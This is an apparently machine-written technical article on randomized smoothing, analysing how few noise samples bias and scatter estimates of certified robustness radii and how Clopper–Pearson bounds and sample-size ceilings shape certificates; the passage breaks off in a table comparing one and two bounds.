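# Estimation error in the certified radii of smoothed classifiers when few noise samples are drawn

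## How randomized smoothing works and where it needs samples

Randomized smoothing builds classifiers, mostly of images, whose answer provably stays the same when someone alters the input by less than a known distance, called the radius. The radius depends on the probability that an ordinary classifier gives its most common answer on copies of the input with random noise added. Nobody can compute this probability exactly for a neural network, so people estimate it by classifying noisy copies and counting the answers. With few copies, the estimate can be far from the true probability, which makes the radius inaccurate too.

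### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, designed by an attacker to make a classifier give the wrong answer. On an image, the change is often invisible. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car read it as a yield sign. Networks are still vulnerable to such attacks. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, attacked eight models for spotting near-duplicate images, with full knowledge of each model's internals, and succeeded 98.6% of the time on average.

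Most early defenses were heuristics, and stronger attacks broke many of them. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, has done better, but testing it shows only that particular attacks failed. A certified defense comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the prediction. Size here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, where each value runs from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

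### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Start with any classifier f, the base classifier. Add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of an input x, run f, and repeat. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return under this noise:

g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Let p_A denote the true probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves it a distance of about 97, while those perturbations have lengths around 1 or less. But the protection depends on the spread of the noise in the direction the attacker chooses, and the spread in any single direction is σ. If the attacker shifts the cloud of noisy copies by a small fraction of σ, most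 of it still overlaps the original cloud, which limits how much the votes of f can change.

The radius theorem turns this into a number. The prediction of g stays the same under every perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The theorem holds for any classifier f, including a network of any size or design.

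Researchers reached this formula over three papers. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind using differential privacy, a theory of how much one record can affect the output of a randomized computation. They used it to produce the first certified classifier for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained larger radii from the same noise using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Cohen and colleagues then proved the formula above and showed it is tight, meaning no larger radius can follow from p_A and p_B alone.

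In practice nearly everyone uses a simpler version. Class probabilities sum to one, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A, and putting 1 − p_A in its place gives

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This is the exact radius, meaning that it contains no sampling error. As Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, it is never larger than the two-probability radius, and it can be much smaller. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the two-probability formula gives 0.38 and the simple one 0.13. When p_A is one half or less, the simple formula certifies nothing, though the two-probability formula may still give a positive radius. The simple formula has a statistical advantage because it leaves only one unknown probability to estimate, while the full formula needs valid bounds on several probabilities that depend on one another.

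### Why the formula holds

Cohen and colleagues prove the theorem by finding the worst base classifier consistent with what is known about f. In the simplest case, there are two classes, A and B, and we know only that f returns A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. When an attacker shifts x by δ, the noisy copies shift with it, and g still predicts A if f returns A on more than half of them. Many classifiers have the same p_A, so the proof must cover the one for which the share drops lowest after the shift.

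Such an f returns A on a region that holds a share p_A of the original cloud and as little as possible of the moved one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best test for telling two distributions apart, this region consists of the points where the original cloud is densest relative to the moved one. For two Gaussians of equal width, the ratio of densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it falls steadily in that direction. The region is therefore everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, so the worst-case f is a linear classifier.

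What remains is arithmetic in one dimension. For the region behind the wall to hold a share p_A of the original cloud, the wall must stand at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the cloud has moved a distance ‖δ‖ toward the wall, the share still behind it is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In other words, the prediction is safe until the center of the cloud reaches the wall.

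If p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the worst-case linear decision boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the input, so the exact radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.4 covers 0.8 standard deviations and can lower the share of votes for A from 0.9 to about 0.68 at worst, which does not change the prediction. At length 0.64, the worst-case share falls to one half and the guarantee ends. A real network is not linear, and its smoothed version may well stay correct at larger distances, but p_A alone is not enough to prove it.

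### Why the probability has to be estimated

For a linear base classifier, p_A is easy to compute. The region where f outputs A is a half-space, and the share of a Gaussian that falls in a half-space depends only on the distance to its edge. A neural network divides a space of thousands of dimensions into regions of no describable shape, so there is no formula for p_A, the share of the Gaussian that falls in one of them. Lecuyer and colleagues faced this problem in 2018, and *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) starts from it too. *RRISE* describes the standard workaround, which is to draw n noise vectors, classify the n noisy copies, and use the leading class's share of the votes as an estimate of p_A.

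A hard vote records only the class that f returns, so each copy contributes a 1 or a 0. Soft voting instead averages the network's scores for each class, which lie between 0 and 1, across the copies. Cohen and colleagues used hard votes, while Lecuyer and colleagues averaged scores. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) proved in *MACER* that the radius formula also holds for soft votes, with the mean scores in place of the probabilities.

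Hard and soft votes define different smoothed classifiers, so they do not estimate the same quantity. For example, if a two-class network gives class A a score of 0.6 on every noisy copy, the hard votes for A are unanimous, so p_A = 1 and the exact radius is infinite. The mean soft vote is 0.6, which gives a radius of 0.13 when σ = 0.5. Sharpening the scores, so that the top class gets nearly all of the total, brings the soft version closer to the hard one. Hard votes suit certification because their count follows a binomial distribution, which has exact confidence bounds. Training needs soft votes because a count of hard votes changes in jumps as the network's weights change and gives no usable gradient.

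### Training, prediction and certification

Noisy copies come into use at three points, and the numbers differ by orders of magnitude.

In training, the noise samples teach f to classify noisy images. Noise at these levels makes an image very different from those in an ordinary training set, and a network that has only seen clean images classifies it badly. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured the effect with standard smoothing at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, training the network with noise raised the smoothed classifier's test accuracy from 8.4% to 63.4%. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 0.4% to 56.5%. The number of noisy copies per image in one training step, k, is usually between 1 and 16. Lecuyer and colleagues used one copy, as did Cohen and colleagues, whose method is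 the k = 1 case of the one in *MACER*. Zhai and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushes up an estimate of the radius, and computed it from 16 copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet. These are tiny samples for estimating a probability, but nobody puts a confidence bound on the result because a training step doesn't certify a radius.

Prediction means finding which class g returns, without certifying a radius. It takes roughly 100 to 10,000 noisy copies. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues returns the class with the most votes if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant, and otherwise abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, and with at most a 0.1% chance of returning the wrong class, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

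Certification takes much more computation than prediction. Cohen and colleagues draw 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the class, then 100,000 new ones to compute a lower confidence bound on that class's probability. They substitute this bound for p_A in the formula to get the certified radius. On 2019 hardware, certifying one ImageNet image this way took 110 seconds, while a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

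Certifying takes more samples than predicting because it requires estimating p_A, while predicting only requires identifying the leading class. A hundred samples are easily enough to identify that class if p_A is 0.9. The radius is most sensitive to p_A when p_A is close to 1. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.16 when p_A is 0.99, 1.55 when it is 0.999 and 1.86 when it is 0.9999. A few hundred samples cannot distinguish the last two cases, in which the classifier errs once in a thousand samples and once in ten thousand. Checking predictions against attacks of a fixed size takes fewer samples. Lecuyer and colleagues did this and found that a few hundred samples kept a large fraction of the certified predictions.

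### Scoring a smoothed classifier

Two summary measures recur in this literature. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. It is a curve, which starts near ordinary accuracy at r = 0 and falls as r grows. The average certified radius, or ACR, compresses the curve into one number: the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified and abstained inputs counting as zero. It equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve. Zhai and colleagues report both for the CIFAR-10 models of Cohen and colleagues:

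| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 65% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 54% | 39% |
| 0.50 | 43% | 41% | 34% |
| 0.75 | 26% | 32% | 28% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 23% | 21% |
| 1.50 | 0% | 9% | 14% |
| ACR | 0.416 | 0.491 | 0.458 |

A higher noise level σ allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The σ = 0.25 column drops abruptly to zero because, for a given σ, a finite number of samples can certify radii only up to a fixed limit, even when every vote agrees. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proves that a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily high average certified radius (ACR).

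### Sampling in current work

The certification procedure that Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019 is still the standard one. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) keep that procedure but shape the noise to follow the natural variation in the data. They draw a much smaller sample than Cohen and colleagues did, using 30 noisy copies to pick the class and 100 to bound its probability.

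Other recent budgets fall in between. For CIFAR-10, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 copies in the first step and 10,000 in the second. For ImageNet, it uses 1,000 in the second step. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses only 20 and 200, but its classifier is a large language model, so each copy presumably takes more computation. Lin and colleagues used the full 100,000 in their comparisons. All four papers allow a failure probability of 0.001, but the number of samples used to compute the bound varies by a factor of a thousand.

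## The raw estimate of the radius: scatter, upward bias and infinite values

The most direct estimate of the radius replaces p_A in the formula with p̂, class A's share of the n votes. The result, σΦ⁻¹(p̂), is the raw estimate. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, makes the same substitution in the two-probability formula and calls the result the maximum-likelihood estimate, because it uses the class probabilities that make the observed votes most likely. The raw estimate does not allow for sampling error, so it cannot serve as a certificate, but it shows what that error looks like.

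### The vote share is unbiased

Suppose we fix class A before looking at the votes. Score each noisy copy 1 if f returns A and 0 if it returns anything else. The average score over all possible noise is p_A, so the vote share also averages p_A, however small n is. Squaring a 1 or a 0 changes nothing, so the squared score averages p_A too, and the variance of a single score is p_A − p_A², or p_A(1 − p_A). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n:

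mean of p̂ = p_A, variance of p̂ = p_A(1 − p_A)/n.

With p_A = 0.9 and n = 100, the vote share has a standard deviation of 0.03, so it typically lies between 0.87 and 0.93. Over many repeated counts with fresh noise, it would average 0.9.

### The radius leans upward

The raw estimate does not have this property, because Φ⁻¹ gets steeper as the probability rises above one half. A vote share of 0.87 gives a radius of 1.13σ, and a share of 0.93 gives 1.48σ, while the exact radius is 1.28σ. The first radius is too low by 0.155σ and the second is too high by 0.194σ, so two equal and opposite errors in the vote share leave the average radius about 0.02σ too high.

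A Taylor expansion gives the general size of the effect. Let z = Φ⁻¹(p_A), and let φ be the normal density, which is the slope of Φ. The slope of an inverse function is one over the slope of the original, so Φ⁻¹ has slope 1/φ(z) at p_A. Differentiating once more, with φ′(z) = −zφ(z), gives a second derivative of z/φ(z)². For vote shares close to p_A,

Φ⁻¹(p̂) ≈ z + (p̂ − p_A)/φ(z) + z(p̂ − p_A)²/(2φ(z)²).

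The middle term averages zero and produces most of the scatter. The last term is positive on both sides of p_A, and its square averages to the variance of the vote share. Multiplying by σ gives

standard deviation ≈ σ√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n)/φ(z),

bias ≈ σz·p_A(1 − p_A)/(2nφ(z)²).

The bias is positive whenever p_A is above one half. Quadrupling the number of samples halves the scatter and cuts the bias to a quarter.

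For p_A = 0.9, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.175. With 100 samples, the scatter is 0.03σ/0.175, or about 0.17σ, and the bias is about +0.02σ. For p_A = 0.99, z is 2.33 and φ(z) is 0.027. With 1,000 samples, the scatter is about 0.12σ and the bias is about +0.016σ. The standard deviation of the vote share is nearly ten times smaller in the second case (0.003 compared with 0.03), but the scatter of the radius is only about 30% smaller because Φ⁻¹ is steeper near one.

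| p_A | Exact radius | Scatter | Bias | Samples needed for under a 1% chance that all votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 1.27σ/√n | 0.20σ/n | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.71σ/√n | 1.87σ/n | 44 |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 3.73σ/√n | 16.2σ/n | 459 |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 9.39σ/√n | 136σ/n | 4,603 |

Counting the dissenting votes, the copies on which f returns a class other than A, gives a rough idea of the scatter. When p_A is close to one, φ(z) is roughly z(1 − p_A), so the scatter is roughly σ/(z√(n(1 − p_A))), where n(1 − p_A) is the expected number of dissenting votes. That number is ten in both worked cases, so their errors are similar despite a tenfold difference in n.

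The literature on small samples usually ignores the bias. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, ignore it when they derive the average certified radius for a given n, and justify this with a numerical check at p_A = 0.9 and n = 1,000. They give the second derivative of Φ⁻¹ at 0.9 as 27.77, which is a third below the value of about 41.6 from the formula z/φ(z)². They then multiply it by 0.00025, the largest possible variance of a vote share from 1,000 samples, and get 0.0069. But the variance reaches that value only at p_A = 0.5. At 0.9 it is 0.00009, so the product with the correct derivative is 0.0037, and the Taylor formula halves that. The bias of the raw estimate is then about 0.002σ, compared with a scatter of 0.054σ and an exact radius of 1.28σ. They are therefore right to ignore the bias at this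 p_A and n, despite the errors in their check.

They limit the claim to probabilities "not too close to 1", and that limit matters more than the misprint. At p_A = 0.999 the second derivative is about 273,000, and the same 1,000 samples would give a bias of 0.14σ if the formula still applied. In the histograms that Seferis and colleagues plot for several trained models, most images have a p_A close to 1.

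### When every vote agrees

The expansion approximates Φ⁻¹ with a parabola, which fits well when the vote share is near p_A but fails at a vote share of one, where Φ⁻¹ is infinite. A vote share of one is common in small samples, and it makes the raw estimate of the radius infinite. All n votes go to A with probability p_A^n, which is 18.5% for p_A = 0.9 and n = 16, and 37% for p_A = 0.99 and n = 100. Sixteen matching votes are very weak evidence that the top-class probability is exactly one, which, as Cohen and colleagues point out, would mean that f returns A almost everywhere in the input space.

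With 16 samples and p_A = 0.9, the raw estimate can take only a few values, and none of them is close to the exact radius of 1.28σ:

| Votes for A | Probability | Raw estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18.5% | infinite |
| 15 | 32.9% | 1.53σ |
| 14 | 27.5% | 1.15σ |
| 13 | 14.2% | 0.89σ |
| 12 | 5.1% | 0.67σ |
| 11 or fewer | 1.7% | 0.49σ or less |

The raw estimate has an infinite mean because one of its possible values is infinite, and negative estimates cannot offset it because they count as a radius of zero. This is true for every finite n, since p_A^n never reaches zero. The bias of the raw estimate is therefore infinite. The formula above describes the bulk of the distribution, excluding the rare infinite estimates, so it does not approximate this bias. For p_A = 0.9 and n = 100, an infinite estimate occurs about once in 38,000 inputs, and the formula is a good guide to the rest. The formula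 is useless when the expected number of dissenting votes is one instead of ten.

Psychologists faced the same problem decades before randomized smoothing existed. In a yes/no detection experiment, they measure sensitivity by d′, which is Φ⁻¹ of the hit rate minus Φ⁻¹ of the false-alarm rate. Multiplied by σ/2, this is the two-probability radius, with the hit and false-alarm rates as the two probabilities. An observer who gets every signal trial right has an infinite d′, so experimenters need a convention for perfect scores. *The sampling distribution of d'* (Miller, 1996) computes the exact mean and variance of d′ under three conventions by summing over all possible counts instead of simulating them. The first convention replaces a count of n out of n with n − 0.5 and a count of zero with 0.5. The second does the same with 0.0001 in place of 0.5, and the third discards any sample that contains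 either count.

Miller's observer is equally accurate on both kinds of trial, so the error in Φ⁻¹ of a single vote share is half the error in d′. The table below shows the biases, in units of σ, converted from his results for d′ = 2.5 (p_A = 0.894), alongside those given by the Taylor formula.

| n | Taylor formula | Replace by n − 0.5 | Replace by n − 0.0001 | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.221 | −0.058 | +1.040 | −0.294 |
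| 16 | +0.111 | +0.058 | +0.477 | −0.055 |
| 32 | +0.055 | +0.061 | +0.128 | +0.037 |
| 64 | +0.028 | +0.032 | +0.034 | +0.031 |
| 128 | +0.014 | +0.015 | +0.015 | +0.015 |

At 16 samples, the convention determines even the sign of the bias, but from about 64 samples on it hardly matters and the bias formula is close. Miller recommends 50 to 100 trials for d′ below 3, and up to 1,000 as it approaches 5. In smoothing terms, these values of d′ correspond to p_A = 0.933 and p_A = 0.994, and the recommended numbers of trials give roughly three to seven expected dissenting votes in both cases. The formula for the scatter is about as accurate as the one for the bias. At n = 128, it gives 0.149σ, while the exact calculation gives 0.154σ.

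Discarding unanimous samples biases the estimate downward when n is small. With p_A = 0.99 and n = 100, for example, a sample that is not unanimous has at most 99 votes for A, so no remaining estimate exceeds the exact radius. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, simulated two corrections that keep the unanimous samples. One replaces only perfect scores, with 1 − 1/(2n), which is the n − 0.5 convention. The other adds half a vote to each side of every count. The second was usually less biased, and it always underestimated d′. With a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials in all, the averages were 3.12 for the first correction and 2.98 for the second. The first can also underestimate d′ badly. It averaged 0.56, again with 100 trials, when the true d′ was 1 and the hit rate was so high that about four-fifths of samples contained no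 misses.

No estimate of the exact radius from n hard votes is unbiased for every p_A. Whatever finite number we assign to each possible count, the average of those numbers over repeated samples is a polynomial in p_A of degree at most n. The exact radius depends on p_A through Φ⁻¹, which is not a polynomial.

### The runner-up and the largest of several shares

The two-probability radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), also needs an estimate of p_B. If we knew in advance which class was the runner-up, its vote share would be an unbiased estimate of p_B, but the curvature of Φ⁻¹ would again bias the radius upward. Φ⁻¹ is concave below one half, so Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's share is too low on average, and subtracting it makes the estimated radius too large.

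In practice we do not know the runner-up, so we take the rival class with the most votes. This adds an error, because the largest of several noisy shares tends to be too high by chance. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) gives a short proof for reinforcement learning, where the same problem arises in choosing between actions. The largest observed average is at least as large as the observed average of the truly best option. Since the observed average of the best option is right on average, the largest observed average must be right or too high on average. The paper states the result for independent variables, but the argument does not need independence, so it also covers vote shares, which must sum to one. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) adds that there is no general unbiased estimator of the largest mean, even when each separate estimate is unbiased.

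Choosing the rival with the most votes inflates the estimate of p_B, which shrinks the estimated radius. This selection effect works against the upward bias from curvature and can easily be larger. Suppose p_A = 0.6 and four rivals have a probability of 0.1 each, which makes the exact two-probability radius 0.77σ. With 100 samples, each rival gets 10 votes on average, but the rival with the most votes gets about 13. That lowers the estimated radius by about 0.08σ, or a tenth of its value, while curvature in the top-class term adds only 0.001σ. All four rivals are tied in this example to make selection matter. With exact ties, the selection effect falls only as 1/√n and is still about 0.009σ at 10,000 samples. If one rival is clearly more probable than the others, it nearly always gets the most votes among them, so the selection effect soon becomes negligible and the upward bias from curvature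 remains.

The scatter also changes, because a vote for A is a vote the runner-up did not get. The two shares therefore tend to err in opposite directions, with covariance −p_A·p_B/n, and these errors add up when the formula takes the difference between the two terms. In the example with four rivals, the scatter at n = 100 would be about 0.13σ if the runner-up were fixed in advance. The largest of four tied shares varies less than any one of them, which reduces the scatter to about 0.10σ, and the selection effect is nearly as large at 0.08σ.

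Choosing the class with the most votes can also inflate that class's vote share. If two classes each have a probability of one half on an input, the exact radius is zero. With 16 votes, however, the larger share averages 0.60, which converts to a radius of 0.25σ. The raw estimate is positive unless the votes split evenly, which happens 20% of the time. Cohen and colleagues avoid this bias by drawing new noisy copies after picking the class. These copies give an unbiased vote share for that class even if it was the wrong choice.

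### Hard and soft votes

Soft votes replace the 1s and 0s with scores in between, which reduces the variance. If a score S lies between 0 and 1, then S² is at most S. The variance of S is the average of S² minus the square of the mean m, so it is at most m − m² = m(1 − m). Hard votes always have this maximum variance, while soft votes with the same mean have less, unless every score is exactly 0 or 1.

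Take a two-class network that gives class A a score of 0.95 on 90% of noisy copies and 0.2 on the other 10%. The hard votes have p_A = 0.9, with the errors already worked out for 100 samples. The mean soft score is 0.875 and one score has a standard deviation of 0.225, compared with 0.3 for a hard vote. Replacing p_A(1 − p_A) by the variance of the scores in the two formulas gives:

| | Exact radius | Scatter, n = 100 | Bias, n = 100 |
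|---|---|---|---|
| Hard votes | 1.28σ | 0.17σ | +0.019σ |
| Soft votes | 1.15σ | 0.11σ | +0.007σ |

The soft estimate has less scatter than the hard one, but it is an estimate of a smaller radius, so this does not make it a better estimate of the hard radius. Sharpening the scores to close the gap between the two radii also raises the scores' variance toward that of hard votes.

Soft votes also avoid most of the infinite values. In this example, 16 samples still include no low score 18.5% of the time, but their mean is then 0.95, which gives a radius of 1.64σ, too high but finite. The softmax, the usual function for turning a network's outputs into scores, never gives exactly one in theory, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds scores within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of one up to one. Applying Φ⁻¹ to each score before averaging is riskier than applying it to the average, because a single extreme score can then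 dominate the result. Liang transforms each soft vote before averaging, but replaces Φ⁻¹ with a Taylor approximation that stays finite.

### Bias and standard error

Bias is the error that remains after averaging an estimate over all possible samples, and the standard error is the typical distance between one estimate and that average. Papers on smoothing sometimes confuse the two. Park and colleagues, who train a network to predict the vote shares so that a new input needs no noisy copies, write that the finite sample gives their training targets an "O(1/√n) estimation bias". These targets are plain vote shares, which are unbiased, and their standard error shrinks as 1/√n. The paper's appendix correctly gives the true probability as the mean of the targets and p(1 − p)/n as their variance.

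The phrase can be read charitably, because Park and colleagues draw the targets once and reuse them in every pass over the training set. An image whose vote share from 10,000 votes came out 0.003 too high keeps that error throughout training, so the error acts like a fixed offset for that image. Other images have errors in the opposite direction, and these errors average out across the training set. A true bias has the same sign for similar images, so it does not average out. Here it appears when a curved function is applied to the vote shares, and it shrinks as 1/n. The radius is one such function, and Park and colleagues derive the bias for another, a training loss that is curved in its targets.

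For a single input, the standard error is a much larger problem than the bias. At p_A = 0.9 and n = 100, it is nine times as large. When we average over a test set, the bias becomes the larger problem. If we average the raw estimates of 10,000 images that all have p_A = 0.9, using 100 samples for each, the standard error of the average is only 0.0017σ, while the bias is still 0.019σ, eleven times as large. More images would reduce the standard error further without changing the bias. They would also make it more likely that some image gets a unanimous vote, which would make the whole average infinite. With 10,000 images, the chance of at least one unanimous vote is already 23%.

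## The certified lower bound and what it guarantees

The raw estimate overstates the exact radius too often to serve as a certificate. With p_A = 0.9 and 100 samples, it does so 45% of the time. Certification therefore replaces the vote share with a lower number, chosen to rarely exceed p_A.

### The procedure

The procedure of Cohen and colleagues, called CERTIFY, has four steps:

1. Classify n₀ noisy copies of the input and let A be the class with the most votes.
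2. Classify n fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A. Call this count k.
3. From k and n, compute a lower bound L on the probability that f returns A. The method of computing L must guarantee that L exceeds this probability in at most a share α of runs.
4. If L is above one half, return class A with the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

With probability at least 1 − α, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class that g predicts everywhere within the returned radius. This is because, with probability at least 1 − α, L is no larger than p_A, the true probability of A. If L is also above one half, then f returns A on more than half of all noisy copies, so g predicts A. The radius theorem then applies with L in place of p_A and gives a radius no larger than the exact one.

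The first batch can be small because the guarantee holds even if the guess from the first step is wrong. A wrong guess picks a class whose probability is at most one half, so CERTIFY abstains unless L exceeds that probability, and α already bounds the chance of that error.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

For the third step, Cohen and colleagues follow Lecuyer and colleagues in using the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. Given k votes out of n, L is the value of p that solves

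P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) = α.

L is the value of p at which a count of k or higher has probability α, such as one in a thousand when α = 0.001. Smaller values of p would make such a count even less likely, so we rule them out. Sun and colleagues equivalently write L as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, with L = 0 when k = 0. Standard software functions return a two-sided interval, which splits the failure probability between its ends, so Cohen and colleagues set the failure probability to 2α in their code and keep only the lower end.

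Suppose that 90 of 100 copies vote for A. If p were 0.9, the probability of 90 or more votes for A would be 58%. The probability is 0.57% at p = 0.8 and falls to 0.1% at p = 0.775. So L = 0.775, and the certified radius is 0.757σ. If p_A is 0.9, the exact radius and the raw estimate are both 1.28σ, and the certified radius is 41% smaller.

The same input can produce other counts. The table compares the three radii when p_A = 0.9, n = 100 and α = 0.001.

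| Votes for A | L | Exact radius | Raw estimate | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.713 | 1.28σ | 1.04σ | 0.56σ |
| 90 | 0.775 | 1.28σ | 1.28σ | 0.76σ |
| 95 | 0.845 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ | 1.01σ |
| 98 | 0.893 | 1.28σ | 2.05σ | 1.24σ |
| 99 | 0.911 | 1.28σ | 2.33σ | 1.35σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.28σ | infinite | 1.50σ |

The certified radius exceeds the exact one only when A gets 99 or 100 votes, which happens in 0.03% of runs. The same reasoning proves the guarantee in general. L exceeds p_A only when A's vote count is so high that, given p_A, the probability of a count at least that high is below α. L therefore exceeds p_A in less than a fraction α of runs.

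This argument holds for any n. A small sample makes certificates smaller but not less safe. For the input in the table, a sample of 65 copies or fewer is even slightly safer, because L stays below 0.9 even when every copy votes for A, so a false certificate is impossible.

### The ceiling

The largest possible L comes from a unanimous vote. Then k = n, the probability of the count is pⁿ, and solving pⁿ = α gives L = α^(1/n). The largest radius that n samples can certify is therefore

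ceiling = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

This limit applies even if f returns A at every point of the input space, where the exact radius is infinite. A positive certified radius requires α^(1/n) to be above one half, so n must exceed log₂(1/α). At α = 0.001 this threshold is about 9.97, so certification takes at least ten unanimous votes, and with exactly ten the certified radius is about 0.003σ.

| n | L for a unanimous vote | Ceiling | At σ = 0.25 | At σ = 0.5 |
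|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | below 0.5 | none | none | none |
| 16 | 0.649 | 0.38σ | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 |

The ceiling rises very slowly with n. For large n, 1 − L is close to ln(1/α)/n, or 6.9/n here, and Φ⁻¹(L) grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of n. Doubling the ceiling from 1.5σ to 3σ means increasing n from 100 to about 5,100. Certifying a radius of 4σ would take 218,000 samples by Cohen and colleagues' formula, though they give only the order of magnitude, about 10⁵.

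Published accuracy curves drop abruptly to zero at the ceiling. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues report 46% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 29% at 1.5 and 0% at 2.0. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.12, where the ceiling is 0.46, accuracy falls from 60% at radius 0.25 to 0% at 0.5. The images at the edge of the drop have unanimous or nearly unanimous votes. Their exact radii may be much larger, and the drop comes from the sample size, not the classifier. The ceiling can also be used to catch mistakes. The summary table at the front of the paper lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 for the ImageNet model with σ = 0.5, but that model's ceiling is 1.91. The detailed results show that the 19% belongs to the model with σ = 1.

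### Why the bound is conservative

In the example with p_A = 0.9, the failure rate was 0.03%, although α allowed 0.1%. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) traces this gap to the vote count, which has only n + 1 possible values for n samples and so gives only n + 1 possible bounds. The failure rate can equal α for at most n + 1 values of p_A, and it is lower for all others. It is zero when p_A is above α^(1/n), because even a unanimous vote then gives a bound below p_A. Well-trained classifiers have many inputs in this range, and these inputs, which have the largest radii, also have the largest gap between the failure rate and α.

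No fixed rule for turning a count into a bound can do better, but a rule with some added randomness can. Voráček draws a number W uniformly between 0 and 1 and takes the bound that solves

P(Binomial(n, p) > k) + W · P(Binomial(n, p) = k) = α.

With W = 1 this is the ordinary bound for k votes, and with W = 0 it is the ordinary bound for k + 1 votes. The randomized bound lies between the two, so it is never lower than the ordinary bound for k votes. Its failure rate is exactly α for every p_A. In the example, the bound still fails at 99 and 100 votes, and now also at 98 votes if W is below 0.42, which raises the failure rate from 0.03% to 0.1%. Voráček proves that no bound with the same guarantee is better at ruling out values below the true probability.

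How much this adds to the radius depends on the random draw W. After a unanimous vote, the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n), as if the failure probability were α/W. With 100,000 samples, the ceiling rises from 3.81σ to only 3.84σ if W = 0.5, and to 4.07σ if W = 0.01. If W is below α, which happens for one unanimous input in a thousand, the formula gives a bound of one and an infinite radius. The guarantee still holds because it limits only how often errors occur, but few users would want to rely on such a certificate. Users must also keep the first W they draw, since redrawing it until the radius looks good would break the guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.12, Voráček found that the randomized bound mainly changed the end of the accuracy curve, near the sudden drop.

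### One bound or two

CERTIFY computes only a lower bound L on p_A and uses 1 − L as an upper bound on p_B. Cohen and colleagues justify this by observing that a single runner-up usually gets most of the votes that do not go to the top class. When these votes are spread over many classes, bounding p_B separately gives a larger radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(U)), where U is the upper bound on p_B.

The drawback is that several bounds must now hold at once. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, so the usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α among them. The table shows the effect for an input with 90 of 100 votes for A, at α = 0.001.

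| Bounds | Other 10 votes all for one class | Other 10 votes for ten different classes |
|---|---|---|
| One, with failure probability α | 0.76σ | 0.76σ |
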